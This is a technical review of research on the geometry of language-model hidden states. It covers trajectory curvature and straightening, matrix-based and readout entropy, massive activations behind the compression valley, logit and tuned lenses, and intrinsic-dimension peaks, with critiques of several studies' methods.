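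## Measuring the curvature of a text's path

Curvature measures how much a text's path turns from token to token. Unlike CKA and intrinsic dimension, it depends on the order of the tokens. Interest in curvature comes from the idea that a straight path is easy to continue, since language models learn to continue texts.

### The angle between steps

Call the hidden states of successive tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The step from token k to the next is v_k = x_{k+1} − x_k, and the curvature is the angle between that step and the following one:

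c_k = arccos [ (v_k · v_{k+1}) / (‖v_k‖ ‖v_{k+1}‖) ]

An angle of 180 degrees means that the path turns straight back. The curvature of a whole text is the average of its angles.

A path through the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 1) has steps (2, 0) and (1, 1). Their inner product is 2 and their lengths are 2 and 1.41. The cosine of the angle between them is 2 / (2 × 1.41) = 0.71, so the path turns by 45 degrees. If the third point is (1, 1) instead, the second step becomes (−1, 1), the cosine is −0.71 and the path turns by 135 degrees. Doubling every coordinate changes neither angle.

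### Why the chance level is 120 degrees

Two unrelated directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so 90 degrees looks like the natural chance level. But successive steps are related even when the points are not, because the first step ends where the second begins. Let a, b and c be independent random points with d coordinates, each with mean zero and variance one. The inner product of the two steps is

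(b − a) · (c − b) = a·b + b·c − a·c − b·b

The first three terms are small because the points are unrelated, but b·b is about d. Each step has a squared length of about 2d. The cosine is therefore about −d/2d = −1/2, which is an angle of 120 degrees. The angle is more than 90 degrees because the path goes out to reach b, wherever b lies, and then tends to come back.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The human language processing system straightens natural speech*, derived the average angle between successive steps for points that are not independent. In their model, each state keeps a fraction φ of the previous one and adds new random variation. The average angle is then arccos((φ − 1)/2), which is 120 degrees for independent points (φ = 0), 104 for φ = 0.5, 93 for φ = 0.9, and 90 for a random walk (φ = 1). A path can therefore look straighter just because it changes more slowly. Only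 an average below 90 degrees requires steps that tend to continue in the same direction.

Some published interpretations of curvature use the wrong chance level. *The Geometry of Thought* interprets a negative average cosine between successive steps as oscillating, "zig-zag" dynamics, but independent points already give −0.5. In *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, Barenholtz (2026) fitted a line to the states of three successive words in GPT-2 Small and compared its direction with the step to the fourth. The average absolute cosine at layer 6 was 0.44, against a baseline of 0.029 for random vectors. However, a line fitted to three evenly spaced points runs parallel to the line from the first to the third, and the next step starts at the third, so independent points would give about 0.5. With five words, the measured value was 0.39, and independent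 points would give 0.45. One word further on, where the fitted line and the step share no point, the measured value dropped to 0.10. Barenholtz concludes from this drop that direction barely persists beyond one word at that layer, but the values before the drop are already below those expected from independent points, so there is little evidence that direction persists even for one word.

A researcher can find the chance level for real hidden states by shuffling the saved states of each text and recomputing the angles. Shuffling the tokens before running the model instead tests whether the model also straightens the paths of texts without structure.

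### Menger curvature and curvature across layers

*The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) uses Menger curvature, which is one divided by the radius of the circle through three successive points. The circle through (0, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 1) has a radius of 2.24, so the Menger curvature is 0.45. Doubling every coordinate halves the curvature to 0.22, although the path still turns by 45 degrees. Since hidden states tend to grow longer with depth, Menger curvature can fall from layer to layer without any change in the path's shape.

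Another path follows a single token through the layers. He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, measure how far this path turns from one layer to the next, and divide its total length by the straight-line distance between its ends. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) counts turns below 80 degrees and above 100 degrees, and compares the counts with those from paths made of random unit vectors. Each step on this path is the update a layer adds, so unrelated updates would give turns of about 90 degrees, not 120. The curvature of this path describes how a model revises its representation of one token, and a paper that reports "curvature" may mean that of either path.

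### The straightening hypothesis

If each frame of a video is a point with one coordinate per pixel, the path from frame to frame usually bends sharply. According to the straightening hypothesis, the visual system straightens this path so that the next frame is easier to predict. Hénaff, Bai and colleagues tested this in *Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories* (2021) by recording from neurons in anaesthetised macaques. For natural clips, the neural path was typically about 10 degrees straighter than it would have been if the neurons had preserved the curvature of the pixel path. For artificial clips that faded from the first frame to the last, which are straight in pixel space, it was about 24 degrees more curved. The straightening was specific to sequences that occur in nature, though statistically significant in only 23 of the 127 recordings of natural clips.

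Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023) gave the first evidence that language models straighten sentences, in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*. They ran 8,408 sentences through GPT-2 XL and found that average curvature fell by around 10 degrees between the first layer and the middle ones, then partly recovered. An untrained copy showed no such drop. Larger GPT-2 models straightened sentences more than smaller ones. They also trained four models of the same size on different amounts of text. The model trained on a million words hardly straightened sentences, and the drop in curvature grew with more training data up to 100 million words, then levelled off.

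Two further experiments related curvature to prediction. In the middle layers, sentences with straighter paths tended to have lower surprisal, meaning their words were more probable given the two preceding words. The researchers also gave GPT-2 XL the first three tokens of each of 5,815 sentences and generated seven more, taking the most probable token each time. The resulting sentences had straighter paths than the human originals. This result is not fully independent of the first, because text made of the most probable tokens has low surprisal by construction.

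The angles between successive steps are too large for the model to be predicting its next full hidden state by extending the last step in a straight line. In the layers that Hosseini and Fedorenko plotted, the average angles for single sentences lie roughly between 100 and 130 degrees. If successive steps have the same length s and differ in direction by an angle θ, extending the last step misses the next state by 2s × sin(θ/2), while assuming that the state will not move misses it by s. Extending the step is therefore more accurate only when θ is below 60 degrees. At 110 degrees, its error is 1.64s. The model might still extrapolate within a few directions, which an angle measured across all dimensions would not show. King and colleagues point to work by Lubana and colleagues, who split each state into a part that is predictable from earlier tokens and a new part, and found that the predictable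 part follows a smooth path.

A simpler explanation, which Hosseini and Fedorenko acknowledge, is that predicting language may favour slowly changing information about context, such as the topic, and that this would straighten paths indirectly. In the model of Xu and colleagues, φ only has to rise from 0 to about 0.3 for curvature to fall from 120 to 110 degrees. Hosseini and Fedorenko suggest training models on artificial data in which only short contexts help prediction. If those models still straightened their paths, slowly changing context could not be the reason.

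### Straightening within a context

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* whether paths also become straighter as a model learns from its prompt. They used the base version of Gemma-2-27B and defined straightening as the curvature at the first layer minus the curvature at a later one. On 600 narrative passages, straightening peaked in layers 15 to 25, and it diminished when they shuffled the tokens.

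They then placed 36 common words at random on a 6 × 6 grid and gave the model long random walks from word to neighbouring word. Late in a 1,024-token walk, but not near the start, the model scored a word's neighbours higher than other words. Five-token test walks, which had not appeared earlier in the prompt, also followed straighter paths late in the context than early. In a harder version, each position on a 4 × 4 grid stood for four related words, and the prompt left out certain word pairs from neighbouring positions. The model still predicted those pairs, and its path over them also straightened.

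Straightening had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores of neighbouring words, but this was over only five context lengths, and both quantities rise with context length. The grid also makes it possible to separate straightening from extrapolation, because the past direction of a random walk does not predict its next step. A walker in the middle of a flat grid is equally likely to go straight on, turn left, turn right or go back, so the average turn is 90 degrees. If the model only learned to place each word's state near those of its neighbours, the angles would fall from about 120 towards 90 degrees without any extrapolation. Plots of the hidden states did come to resemble the grid as the context grew.

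Straightening failed to accompany success in question-and-answer prompts. In one task the model saw eight examples such as "Q: Latvia A: Riga" and then had to answer a ninth question. Hosseini and colleagues looked only at prompts that the model answered correctly, and measured three parts of each example separately:

| Part | Change in straightening over the examples |
|---|---|
| Question ("Latvia") | sharp drop after the first example, then little change |
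| Formatting between question and answer | steady rise |
| Answer ("Riga") | no significant change |

In other few-shot tasks, such as counting the colours in a list of animals and colours, the path also straightened over the formatting but showed no consistent pattern over the answers. In multiple-choice riddles, adding eight solved examples straightened the path over the list of options but made it more bent over the answer. The path therefore straightens where the text repeats a predictable template, and a model can produce the right answer without this straightening. One weakness is that many answers are only a token or two long. An angle needs three states, so the measurement for a short answer depends on few angles and partly on the surrounding tokens.

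The study also reports that Menger curvature agreed with the angle. The agreement is not independent support, because the researchers first scaled every step to length one. Menger curvature then equals 2 × sin(θ/2), which depends only on the angle.

### Curvature and output entropy

King and colleagues averaged the last three angles (spanning five tokens) before each prediction, because a whole-sentence average cannot show whether a bend at one point makes the model less certain about the next word. The correlation between this local average and output entropy peaked at about 0.15 around the layers where paths are straightest, near layer 23 of 48 in GPT-2 XL. Pythia-2.8B had the same pattern, and longer windows did not predict entropy any better.

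The correlation between curvature and entropy develops during training. Pythia's developers released copies of the model from throughout its training on 300 billion tokens. In the copies from the first 0.07% of training, curvature was high at every layer and only weakly related to entropy. At about 0.7%, curvature fell sharply in the early and middle layers as its correlation with entropy rose. Many other things change in a model at that stage, so the timing does not show that one change caused the other. However, the weak correlation early in training does rule out the architecture alone as the source.

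### Moving hidden states along the path

King and colleagues linked entropy to curvature through an intervention. They shifted the hidden state of one token at a middle layer and let the model finish its computation. Each shift was a fifth as long as the step to the next token. They made 300 shifts per token in each of five conditions and correlated the change in curvature with the change in entropy.

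| Condition | Directions of the push | Did entropy follow curvature? |
|---|---|---|
| Full space | any direction | no |
| Random subspace | a random plane | no |
| Activation subspace | the two directions in which hidden states at that layer vary most | no |
| Trajectory subspace | the two directions in which the text's own steps vary most | yes |
| Planar subspace | the plane of the two most recent steps | yes, most strongly |

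The activation subspace is the most useful control because it tests whether any directions that matter in the data would have the same effect. King and colleagues conclude from the three negative results that the model is robust to curvature changes away from the path.

That conclusion does not follow, because the correlation would be weak in the full-space condition even if curvature mattered. A small push changes the last angle almost entirely through its component in the plane of the last two steps. In GPT-2 XL's 1,600 dimensions, a random push has about a fortieth of its length along any given direction, so it turns the last step by roughly 0.3 degrees. A push within the plane can turn it by about 11 degrees, if the steps are similar in length. Random pushes therefore hardly change curvature, but they change much else that may affect entropy. The researchers reweighted the results so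 that changes in curvature had similar sizes in all five conditions, but a change of 0.3 degrees in the full-space condition still comes with a much larger movement in unrelated directions.

The positive result is more informative because, within the plane, entropy rose with curvature on average across tokens, whereas an arbitrary effect would be positive for some tokens and negative for others. But these pushes change more than curvature. Straightening the last turn means moving the current state in the direction of the previous step, which is the difference between the states of the two preceding tokens. This adds some of the previous token's state and subtracts some of the state before it. Entropy might depend on this change in content and not on the angle. The paper's formula also counts the step to the next token among the text's own steps, so pushes in the trajectory subspace may carry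 information about the token the model has to predict.

In Pythia-2.8B, pushes along the path at late layers produced the opposite relation, with entropy falling as curvature rose. They also scrambled the model's ranking of possible next tokens, which pushes at middle layers had largely preserved. King and colleagues reasonably treat the reversal as general disruption, but it means that a push along the path can change entropy other than through curvature. A stronger test would bend the path by moving an earlier token's state and leaving the current one alone. If curvature itself matters, entropy should respond in the same way.

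### Training straighter and more bent models

King and colleagues also changed curvature through training, which avoids pushing states into positions the model would never produce. They trained models with the 12-layer GPT-2 Small architecture on 100 million tokens. They penalized the average angle at layers 7 and 8 in one version, rewarded larger angles in another, and did neither in a baseline. They trained three models of each kind from different random starting points.

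Curvature in the middle layers changed as intended, and all three versions predicted held-out text about equally well. Compared with the baseline, the models with straighter paths had lower output entropy on all three test collections, and those with more curved paths had higher entropy on two of the three. King and colleagues describe the effects as small.

For these figures, the researchers kept only the sentences whose paths were straighter in the penalised models than in the baseline and more bent in the rewarded models, so the average effect over all sentences is unknown. This selection could also produce an effect by itself. Separately trained models differ by chance, and a sentence that is easy for one of them may be both straighter and lower in entropy in that model. Choosing sentences for their lower curvature would then also favour lower entropy, even if the penalty had no effect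 on entropy. Selecting the sentences with one set of trained models and measuring entropy in another would remove most of this problem, as would reporting results for all sentences.

It is also unclear whether lower entropy is an improvement. In a model whose confidence matches its accuracy, average entropy equals average prediction loss. If entropy falls and the loss does not, the model may have become overconfident or may have been underconfident before. King and colleagues did not test which was the case.

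The models are small by current standards. Larger models straighten their paths more, so a penalty on curvature might have a greater effect on them, or it might have none because they have already straightened their paths as much as is useful. A model can also satisfy the penalty by adding to every state a drift that grows with the token's position, which would straighten all paths without changing how the model represents the text. The experiment makes it plausible that training for straightness slightly lowers entropy in a 12-layer model, but the size of the effect in a modern model remains unknown.

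### Brain responses, reading times and sentence boundaries

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models*, used Pythia's hidden states to predict brain scans of five people reading 1,000 sentences. As training went on, curvature fell and the predictions improved, with correlations between the two stronger than −0.9 in most language regions. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate, so the researchers adjusted for training progress and for stable differences between layers. After this adjustment, lower curvature still went with better predictions for four of the six brain measures in the one-billion-parameter model. In the three smaller models, this held for at most one measure.

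Xu and colleagues looked for straightening in the brains of people listening to stories. When they computed angles directly from the scans, they found no trend from auditory to higher language areas, because noise adds bends to any path. They therefore estimated φ from how slowly the responses changed and converted it to an angle, which was about 3 degrees lower in the prefrontal cortex than in the auditory cortex. This estimate uses only the speed of change and does not measure direction separately, so it cannot distinguish straightening from slower change.

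When He and colleagues ran stories through Qwen3-4B, the path turned more sharply just before a sentence ended and was straightest at its final word. Knowing whether a word ended a sentence considerably improved predictions of curvature that already used measures of grammatical and semantic difficulty, but it improved predictions of surprisal only a little. Part of the effect may come from punctuation, because the hidden state for a final word included its full stop.

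Barenholtz used the same stories to predict how long people take to read each word. The predictor was the distance between the word's hidden state and the point reached by extending a line through the previous three hidden states. This distance was almost unrelated to surprisal, and people took slightly longer to read words with a larger distance. Among words of low surprisal, a large distance raised the logarithm of reading time by 0.008, compared with 0.039 for high surprisal alone. He and colleagues found that people slow down at the final word of a sentence, where the path is straightest. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the studies used different models and layers, and the angle at a final word includes the step to the next sentence, which the reader has not yet seen.

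## Measuring entropy from layer to layer

Papers on language models use "entropy" for at least four quantities. One describes the geometry of a set of hidden states, as intrinsic dimension does, and the others describe predictions or attention. These quantities can change in opposite directions from one layer to the next, so a claim that entropy falls with depth is ambiguous unless the paper specifies which entropy.

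### Four quantities with one name

Entropy is calculated from a list of shares that add up to one:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Entropy is zero when one share makes up the whole total and log n when all n shares are equal. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The four quantities apply this formula to different lists.

| Quantity | What the shares divide up | A low value means |
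|---|---|---|
| Matrix-based entropy | a cloud's total squared length, among directions | a few directions hold most of it |
| Layer-readout entropy | next-token probability decoded from an intermediate layer | the decoded prediction favours a few tokens |
| Output entropy | the model's actual next-token probability | the model's prediction favours a few tokens |
| Attention entropy | one token's attention, among itself and earlier tokens | the token draws on a few positions |

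Attention entropy measures how widely a token gathers information. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues averaged it over all the tokens of a text and found that it typically fell by about half after the first few layers (*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, 2025). A low value does not show where the attention goes, because the entropy is zero both for a token that attends only to itself and for one that attends only to the start of the text.

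Matrix-based entropy can be high when layer-readout entropy is low, and vice versa. Suppose a text has four tokens whose hidden states are equally long and at right angles to one another. If the decoder turns each state into a near-certain prediction of a different token, the matrix-based entropy is 1.39 nats, the maximum for four tokens, while the layer-readout entropy is close to zero. If the four states are identical and each decodes to 1,024 equally likely tokens, the matrix-based entropy is zero and the layer-readout entropy is 6.9 nats.

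Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found something similar in the last layers of real models, where matrix-based entropy rises as the tokens' states spread over more directions, while layer-readout entropy falls as the predictions sharpen.

### Matrix-based entropy and its order

To compute matrix-based entropy, form the Gram matrix of the cloud, find its eigenvalues, and divide each by their sum to get shares p_i. *Layer by Layer* defines a whole family of entropies from these shares, with an order α that the researcher chooses:

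S_α = 1/(1 − α) × log Σ p_i^α

As α approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary formula −Σ p_i log p_i, which most language-model studies use. Exponentiating the entropy S gives the effective rank, e^S, which expresses the result as a number of directions.

| Eigenvalue shares | Entropy at order 1 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 nats | 1.2 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 nats | 4 |

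Both clouds occupy four directions, but the first is nearly a line. Order 0 counts every direction equally, and higher orders give more weight to the largest shares. The first cloud's effective rank is therefore 4 at order 0, 1.18 at order 1 and 1.06 at order 2. The order-2 value is the participation ratio if the cloud's mean has been subtracted. The second cloud has an effective rank of 4 at every order.

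Several other choices affect the number. Roy and Vetterli's original effective rank computes the shares from the singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues. This raises the first cloud's effective rank from 1.2 to 2.2. Some papers divide the entropy by its maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.12 for the first cloud.

Subtracting the mean can matter more than any of these. CKA requires this step, but the usual definition of matrix-based entropy leaves it out, so a direction that all the points share counts as variation. Suppose 1,000 last-token states have equal lengths and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.8, the average that Schulte and Rügamer found in Pythia-6.9B. The shared direction accounts for 80% of the total squared length, and the effective rank is about 6.6. Subtracting the mean raises the effective rank to 999.

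The number of tokens also limits entropy, which cannot exceed log n for n points. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Representation Matter?*, fed Pythia-410M altered and random prompts. Entropy rose with prompt length. Replacing more tokens with a single repeated token lowered entropy in the middle layers, while replacing more with random tokens raised it, especially in the early layers. Comparisons between sets of texts therefore need prompts of equal length with similar amounts of repetition.

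### The compression valley

In many language models, the matrix-based entropy of the tokens within a text falls sharply after the early layers and rises again towards the last ones. Researchers call this the compression valley. *Layer by Layer* found the valley in models trained to predict the next token, and a milder version in models such as BERT. It interprets the valley as a bottleneck where the model discards noise and keeps important information.

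Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that a massive activation makes one token's hidden state so long that it dominates the Gram matrix. Let M be the squared length of that state and R the total squared length of all the others. The direction of the long state accounts for at least M of the total M + R, and the top eigenvalue is at least as large as the amount along any one direction. Its share p₁ therefore satisfies

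p₁ ≥ M / (M + R)

If the other tokens point partly in the same direction, the share is higher still. Writing p for this lower limit and r for the number of directions the cloud occupies, the entropy is at most

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1)

For LLaMA2-7B's largest massive activation in a 1,024-token prompt, p is about 0.976. The entropy is then at most 0.28 nats, which corresponds to an effective rank of 1.3, no matter how much the other 1,023 tokens vary.

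The researchers then checked whether the valley and the massive activations coincide. They ran 7,500 school mathematics problems through six models with between 410 million and 8 billion parameters. At every layer, they recorded matrix-based entropy, the length of the first token's state, and how many attention heads concentrated on that token, a pattern known as an attention sink. All three changed together, at a layer that was fixed for each model. Across models, layer-to-layer changes in the length of the first token's state had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy. The researchers also compared the formula with measured values in Pythia-410M and found that the limit was nearly exact in the middle layers.

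The entropy recovers towards the end of the network because the other tokens' states grow until the first token's state is less than ten times as long as theirs. Even a token ten times as long as each of 1,023 others holds only 9% of the total squared length, which is too little to keep the entropy low.

### Removing the massive activation

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the explanation by deleting what the first layer's feed-forward block in LLaMA3-8B adds to the first token, which is the source of that token's massive activation. The token's state was then at most about twice as long as the others, when normally it is over a hundred times as long. Entropy remained between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. Qwen2-7B and Pythia-410M build up their massive activations in more than one stage. Deleting one stage weakened the entropy valley,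 and deleting all of them removed it.

It is less clear how varied the remaining states were, because the paper's text gives these entropies in bits but the paper labels other plots of the same quantity as normalised. An entropy of 0.5 bits corresponds to an effective rank of 1.4, so one direction would still dominate. A normalised entropy of 0.5 in a 200-token prompt corresponds to an effective rank of about 14.

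The intervention shows that massive activations cause the valley in these models, but it does not measure the other tokens in the unaltered model. Without attention sinks, every later layer mixes information differently, so the other tokens' states also change. Dropping the long token's row from the unaltered model's saved matrix and recomputing the entropy would measure the other tokens directly. Any remaining fall in entropy must come from them.

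The row to drop is not always the first, so *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) finds the token with the long vector by looking for the largest activations in the text. The same imbalance arises differently in Gemma-7B, where all the token vectors start out long and the entropy valley appears when every vector except the first shrinks.

Dropping the first token's row loses almost no information about the text. If every prompt starts with the same beginning-of-sequence token, that token's hidden state is identical in all of them, because it cannot attend to later tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* found that even when the first token varies, its hidden state points in nearly the same direction for every input once the massive activation has formed.

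Schulte and Rügamer computed entropy from clouds of last-token states, which mostly exclude the long token, and found a peak instead of a valley. Entropy can therefore have a valley within texts and a peak across them, and neither profile alone shows that a model compresses information in its middle layers.

Massive activations might also explain why, in the middle layers of transformers, prompts from a medical chatbot dataset fell into two groups, one with high entropy and one with low. Skean and colleagues reported this split but left it unexplained, since the prompts' length, complexity and overlap with the training data did not account for it. Comparing which tokens develop massive activations in each group could test this explanation.

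### Whether low entropy means better representations

The usefulness of middle layers supported the bottleneck interpretation. *Layer by Layer* used each layer's states as text embeddings on 32 tasks, such as classification and clustering, and found that the best layer was often near the middle and beat the last by up to 16%. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the test on more models and found the best scores between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the model.

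Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found that embedding scores peaked later, typically in the last few layers, though not always in the very last. They also tested whether a sentence's hidden state is closer to that of a paraphrase than to that of a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 did poorly on this test at 40–60% of depth, where entropy is lowest or just starting to recover, and improved only in later layers. Scores on several kinds of embedding task dipped in the same region. One embedding model had a similar dip even though its entropy hardly changed with depth, so low entropy cannot be the whole cause.

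This disagreement is unsurprising if one uninformative token produces the valley. The entropy then depends little on the tokens that carry the meaning, so there is no reason to expect the best or worst embeddings at the layer where entropy is lowest.

A model can also predict well without a large drop in entropy in its middle layers. In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) trained models whose middle layers were narrower than the early and late ones. At 2 billion parameters, a standard model's normalised entropy dropped almost to zero in the middle layers, while the narrowed model avoided this drop and had a slightly lower prediction loss (2.726 against 2.751). The comparison does not show that higher entropy improved the predictions, because the design changed much else. The entropy measurement also included coordinates that the narrow layers left unchanged,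 which may have kept the entropy up.

In *Surfing the Activation Wave*, Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) used matrix-based entropy to choose layers for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them. Some systems give the small model hidden states from the large one. For Qwen3-4B, choosing three layers whose combined states had high entropy increased the number of accepted tokens by 1.6–2.2% over the usual choice of three fixed depths. The lowest-entropy set did worst, but it consisted of the first two layers and the last, so depth could explain the result. Entropy alone was not a sufficient guide, because the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B also had high entropy. The researchers therefore added a rule that a layer chosen on its own must come from the second half of the network.

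### Decoding an intermediate layer

Layer-readout entropy requires a next-token prediction from a layer that does not normally make one. The simplest way to get one is the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It treats the hidden state h as if it had come from the last layer:

probabilities = softmax(W × Norm(h))

Here Norm is the model's final normalisation and W is the matrix that produces one score per vocabulary token. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which uses these entropies to detect hallucinations, applies the same formula to the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks.

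Leaving out the normalisation can create a false trend. Suppose only two tokens are possible and their scores differ by 1, which gives an entropy of 0.58 nats. If the hidden state doubles in length but keeps the same direction, the scores differ by 2 and the entropy falls to 0.37 nats. Hidden states tend to grow with depth, so without normalisation the entropy could fall for this reason alone.

Even with normalisation, the logit lens can mislead in early layers, because training fits W to the states of the last layer only. An early layer might represent "Seattle" along a direction that later layers convert into the one W maps to that token. The logit lens would then give a nearly even spread over tokens even though the information is present. Entropy can also be misleadingly low in the many models that use the same table of vectors for input and output. An early state in such a model may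 still be close to the vector of the token just read, so decoding the state for "city" may return "city" before the model has formed any prediction of the next word.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, corrects for these differences by training a translator for each layer:

probabilities = softmax(W × Norm(A h + b))

Each layer has its own matrix A and offset b, trained to make the decoded probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible. A can rotate the early layer's "Seattle" direction into the one that W decodes as "Seattle". If a state contains no useful information about the next token, the translator's best output is the average next-token distribution, so high entropy is easier to interpret than with the logit lens.

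The drawback of this correction is that the translator, like a linear probe, can extract information the model never uses. A sharp prediction from the tuned lens at layer 10 therefore does not show that the model's answer is fixed by then. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared the two lenses on multiple-choice questions in three models and found that accuracy changed with depth in much the same way for both. The entropy from the two lenses could still differ, because two sets of probabilities can favour the same answer with very different confidence.

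### What the trajectories distinguish

In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens to compute entropy at every layer for each generated token. They interpret a rise as the model adding candidates for the next token and a fall as removing some. To check this, they counted the tokens needed to cover 60% of the probability at each layer. The rank correlation between changes in this count and changes in entropy was 0.74 to 0.88 in four models.

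They compared 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. GPT models started with high entropy that gradually fell, while Llama models started low, rose to a long plateau and fell near the end. Models of different sizes in one family had similar trajectories once depth was expressed as a fraction of the total. A classifier that gives each trajectory the label of its nearest neighbours identified the family with an F1 score of 98%. However, the random split into training and test data could put trajectories from the same model in both, so this score does not show that the classifier would recognise the family of a new model.

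To compare tasks, they asked six models to continue a short story, count its words, or identify its main idea or subject. The same kind of classifier separated the three tasks with an AUC of 95–98%, where 50% is chance. It distinguished poems, scientific pieces and chat logs generated by two models with an AUC of 98–99%.

These results may partly reflect the generated words, since a word count and a story differ in wording as well as in the computation behind them. In a separate run of the story experiment with Gemma-2-2B, the first layer's entropy alone gave an AUC of 68%, although that layer has done little processing. The last layer alone gave 77%, and all layers together gave 90%. The full trajectory therefore contains information that output entropy lacks. Comparing these results with those of a classifier given only the generated text would show how much of that information concerns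 the model's internal processing.

Ali and colleagues also skipped selected layers while six models answered multiple-choice questions. In the Llama models, skipping the single layer with the largest rise in entropy reduced accuracy to chance. In three of the four Gemma models, skipping layers where entropy rose did more harm than skipping layers where it fell, but in the fourth it did less. Skipping a layer removes everything it does, so these results don't show that accuracy depends on adding candidates. In Llama, the largest rise may come early, where massive activations form, and Sun and colleagues found that deleting these activations is enough to ruin accuracy in LLaMA2-7B.

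### What a falling trajectory shows

When layer-readout entropy falls, the decoded prediction is becoming concentrated on fewer tokens. With the logit lens, this may be because the model is narrowing down its prediction or because its hidden states are becoming better aligned with the final decoder. If the tuned lens shows a similar fall at the same depth, the second explanation is less likely.

A fall in entropy does not show that the model knows the answer. Entropy does not depend on which tokens the probabilities belong to, so a model that wrongly completed the Space Needle sentence with "Paris" could have exactly the same trajectory as one that completed it with "Seattle". Entropy can also fall when the prediction does not concern a fact. After "The Space Need", a model can be nearly certain of "le" because it knows how the word is spelled. Conversely, a model that knows an answer may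 divide its probability equally between two correct ways of phrasing it, which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats instead of zero.

Wu and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct token alongside the entropy, which separates growing confidence from growing accuracy. Confidence and accuracy are only loosely related. On multiple-choice questions, Ali and colleagues' classifier distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of just 67–74%.

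## Using layer profiles to locate stages of processing

There is good evidence that hidden states change in character partway through a model, but it is harder to show what the layers before and after the change do. Researchers often interpret a layer profile as showing that the early layers handle individual words, the middle layers work out what the text is about, and the last layers turn the result into a prediction.

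### The intrinsic-dimension peak

Cheng and colleagues looked for such a change in the ID of last-token states in five models: OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. Each has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and between 6.5 and 8 billion parameters. In four models the ID peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. Pythia models with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters also had a peak, which was higher in the larger model. Their controls with shuffled text and untrained models showed that the peak depends on both meaningful text and training.

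A peak in ID shows where last-token states vary in the most ways, but not what the variation is about. As a first step towards finding out, the researchers measured how far each layer had departed from the input. They took each passage's nearest neighbour at one layer, A, and looked up how near it was at another layer, B:

Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × average rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A

This quantity, the information imbalance, is near 0 when neighbours in A are also neighbours in B, and near 1 when neighbours in A give no information about neighbours in B. Unlike CKA, it is asymmetric, because A can predict B's neighbours better than B predicts A's. Around the ID peak, the imbalance from the current layer to the first was high, so passages that were close together at the peak had mostly not been close together in the first layer.

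Peak layers in different models predicted one another's neighbours, and linear CKA gave broadly similar results. Pythia and OPT, which had the highest IDs, predicted the other models' neighbours better than those models predicted theirs. But the agreement may be fairly coarse. Cheng and colleagues count an imbalance of up to 0.1 as low, which with 10,000 passages means that a passage's nearest neighbour in one model can rank about 500th on average in the other. Some layers outside the peak also agreed across models.

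Across 15 combinations of model and text collection, models whose ID peak started earlier tended to predict text better, as measured by lower surprisal (rank correlation 0.65). A higher peak also tended to go with lower surprisal, but this correlation (−0.46) was not statistically significant. The 15 points come from only five models, which also differ in training data and tokeniser, so both results are weak evidence that an early or high peak makes a model better.

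Valeriani and colleagues found a similar early peak in 2023, mostly in transformers trained on proteins and images, with a preliminary look at one language model. They concluded that meaning emerges in the low-ID valley after the peak, while Cheng and colleagues place it in the peak itself. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the methods may explain part of the difference, because the earlier study averaged over tokens and tested for meaning with nearest neighbours, while theirs used last-token states and trained probes.

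### What probes find around the peak

Cheng and colleagues trained a small neural network on each layer's hidden states for each of five tasks:

| Task | What the probe has to detect | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence Length | which of five length ranges the sentence falls in | drops sharply at or just before the start of the peak |
| Word Content | which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | drops early, then partly recovers after the peak |
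| Bigram Shift | whether two neighbouring words have changed places | levels off during the peak |
| Coordination Inversion | whether two clauses have changed places | levels off during the peak |
| Odd Man Out | whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb | levels off during the peak |

When the researchers shuffled the labels, the probes performed at chance, so they had not simply memorised the data. As in the last three tasks, the accuracy of linear classifiers for film-review sentiment and comment toxicity levelled off within the peak and stayed high afterwards.

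In most of the models, the overlap between the ID peak and the layers where probes were most accurate is weak evidence that the two are related, because a peak from layer 7 to layer 20 covers over 40% of the network. OPT provides a better test because its peak is later and narrower. Its probes also reached their best accuracy later, which would be surprising if ID and the probe results were unrelated, though this is only one model.

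The choice of tasks also favours finding a clear transition. Cheng and colleagues left out three tasks, which tested verb tense and whether the subject and object are singular or plural, because probes did almost perfectly at every layer. They suspect that these probes relied on superficial cues. If so, other probes could have done the same. Otherwise, some grammatical information is available well before the peak.

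Other findings also link the ID peak to language processing. Baroni and colleagues found that nested sentences have higher ID from around the peak onwards, which suggests that clause structure affects the last-token state by that depth. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* reports that layers with higher ID tend to predict people's brain responses to language better.

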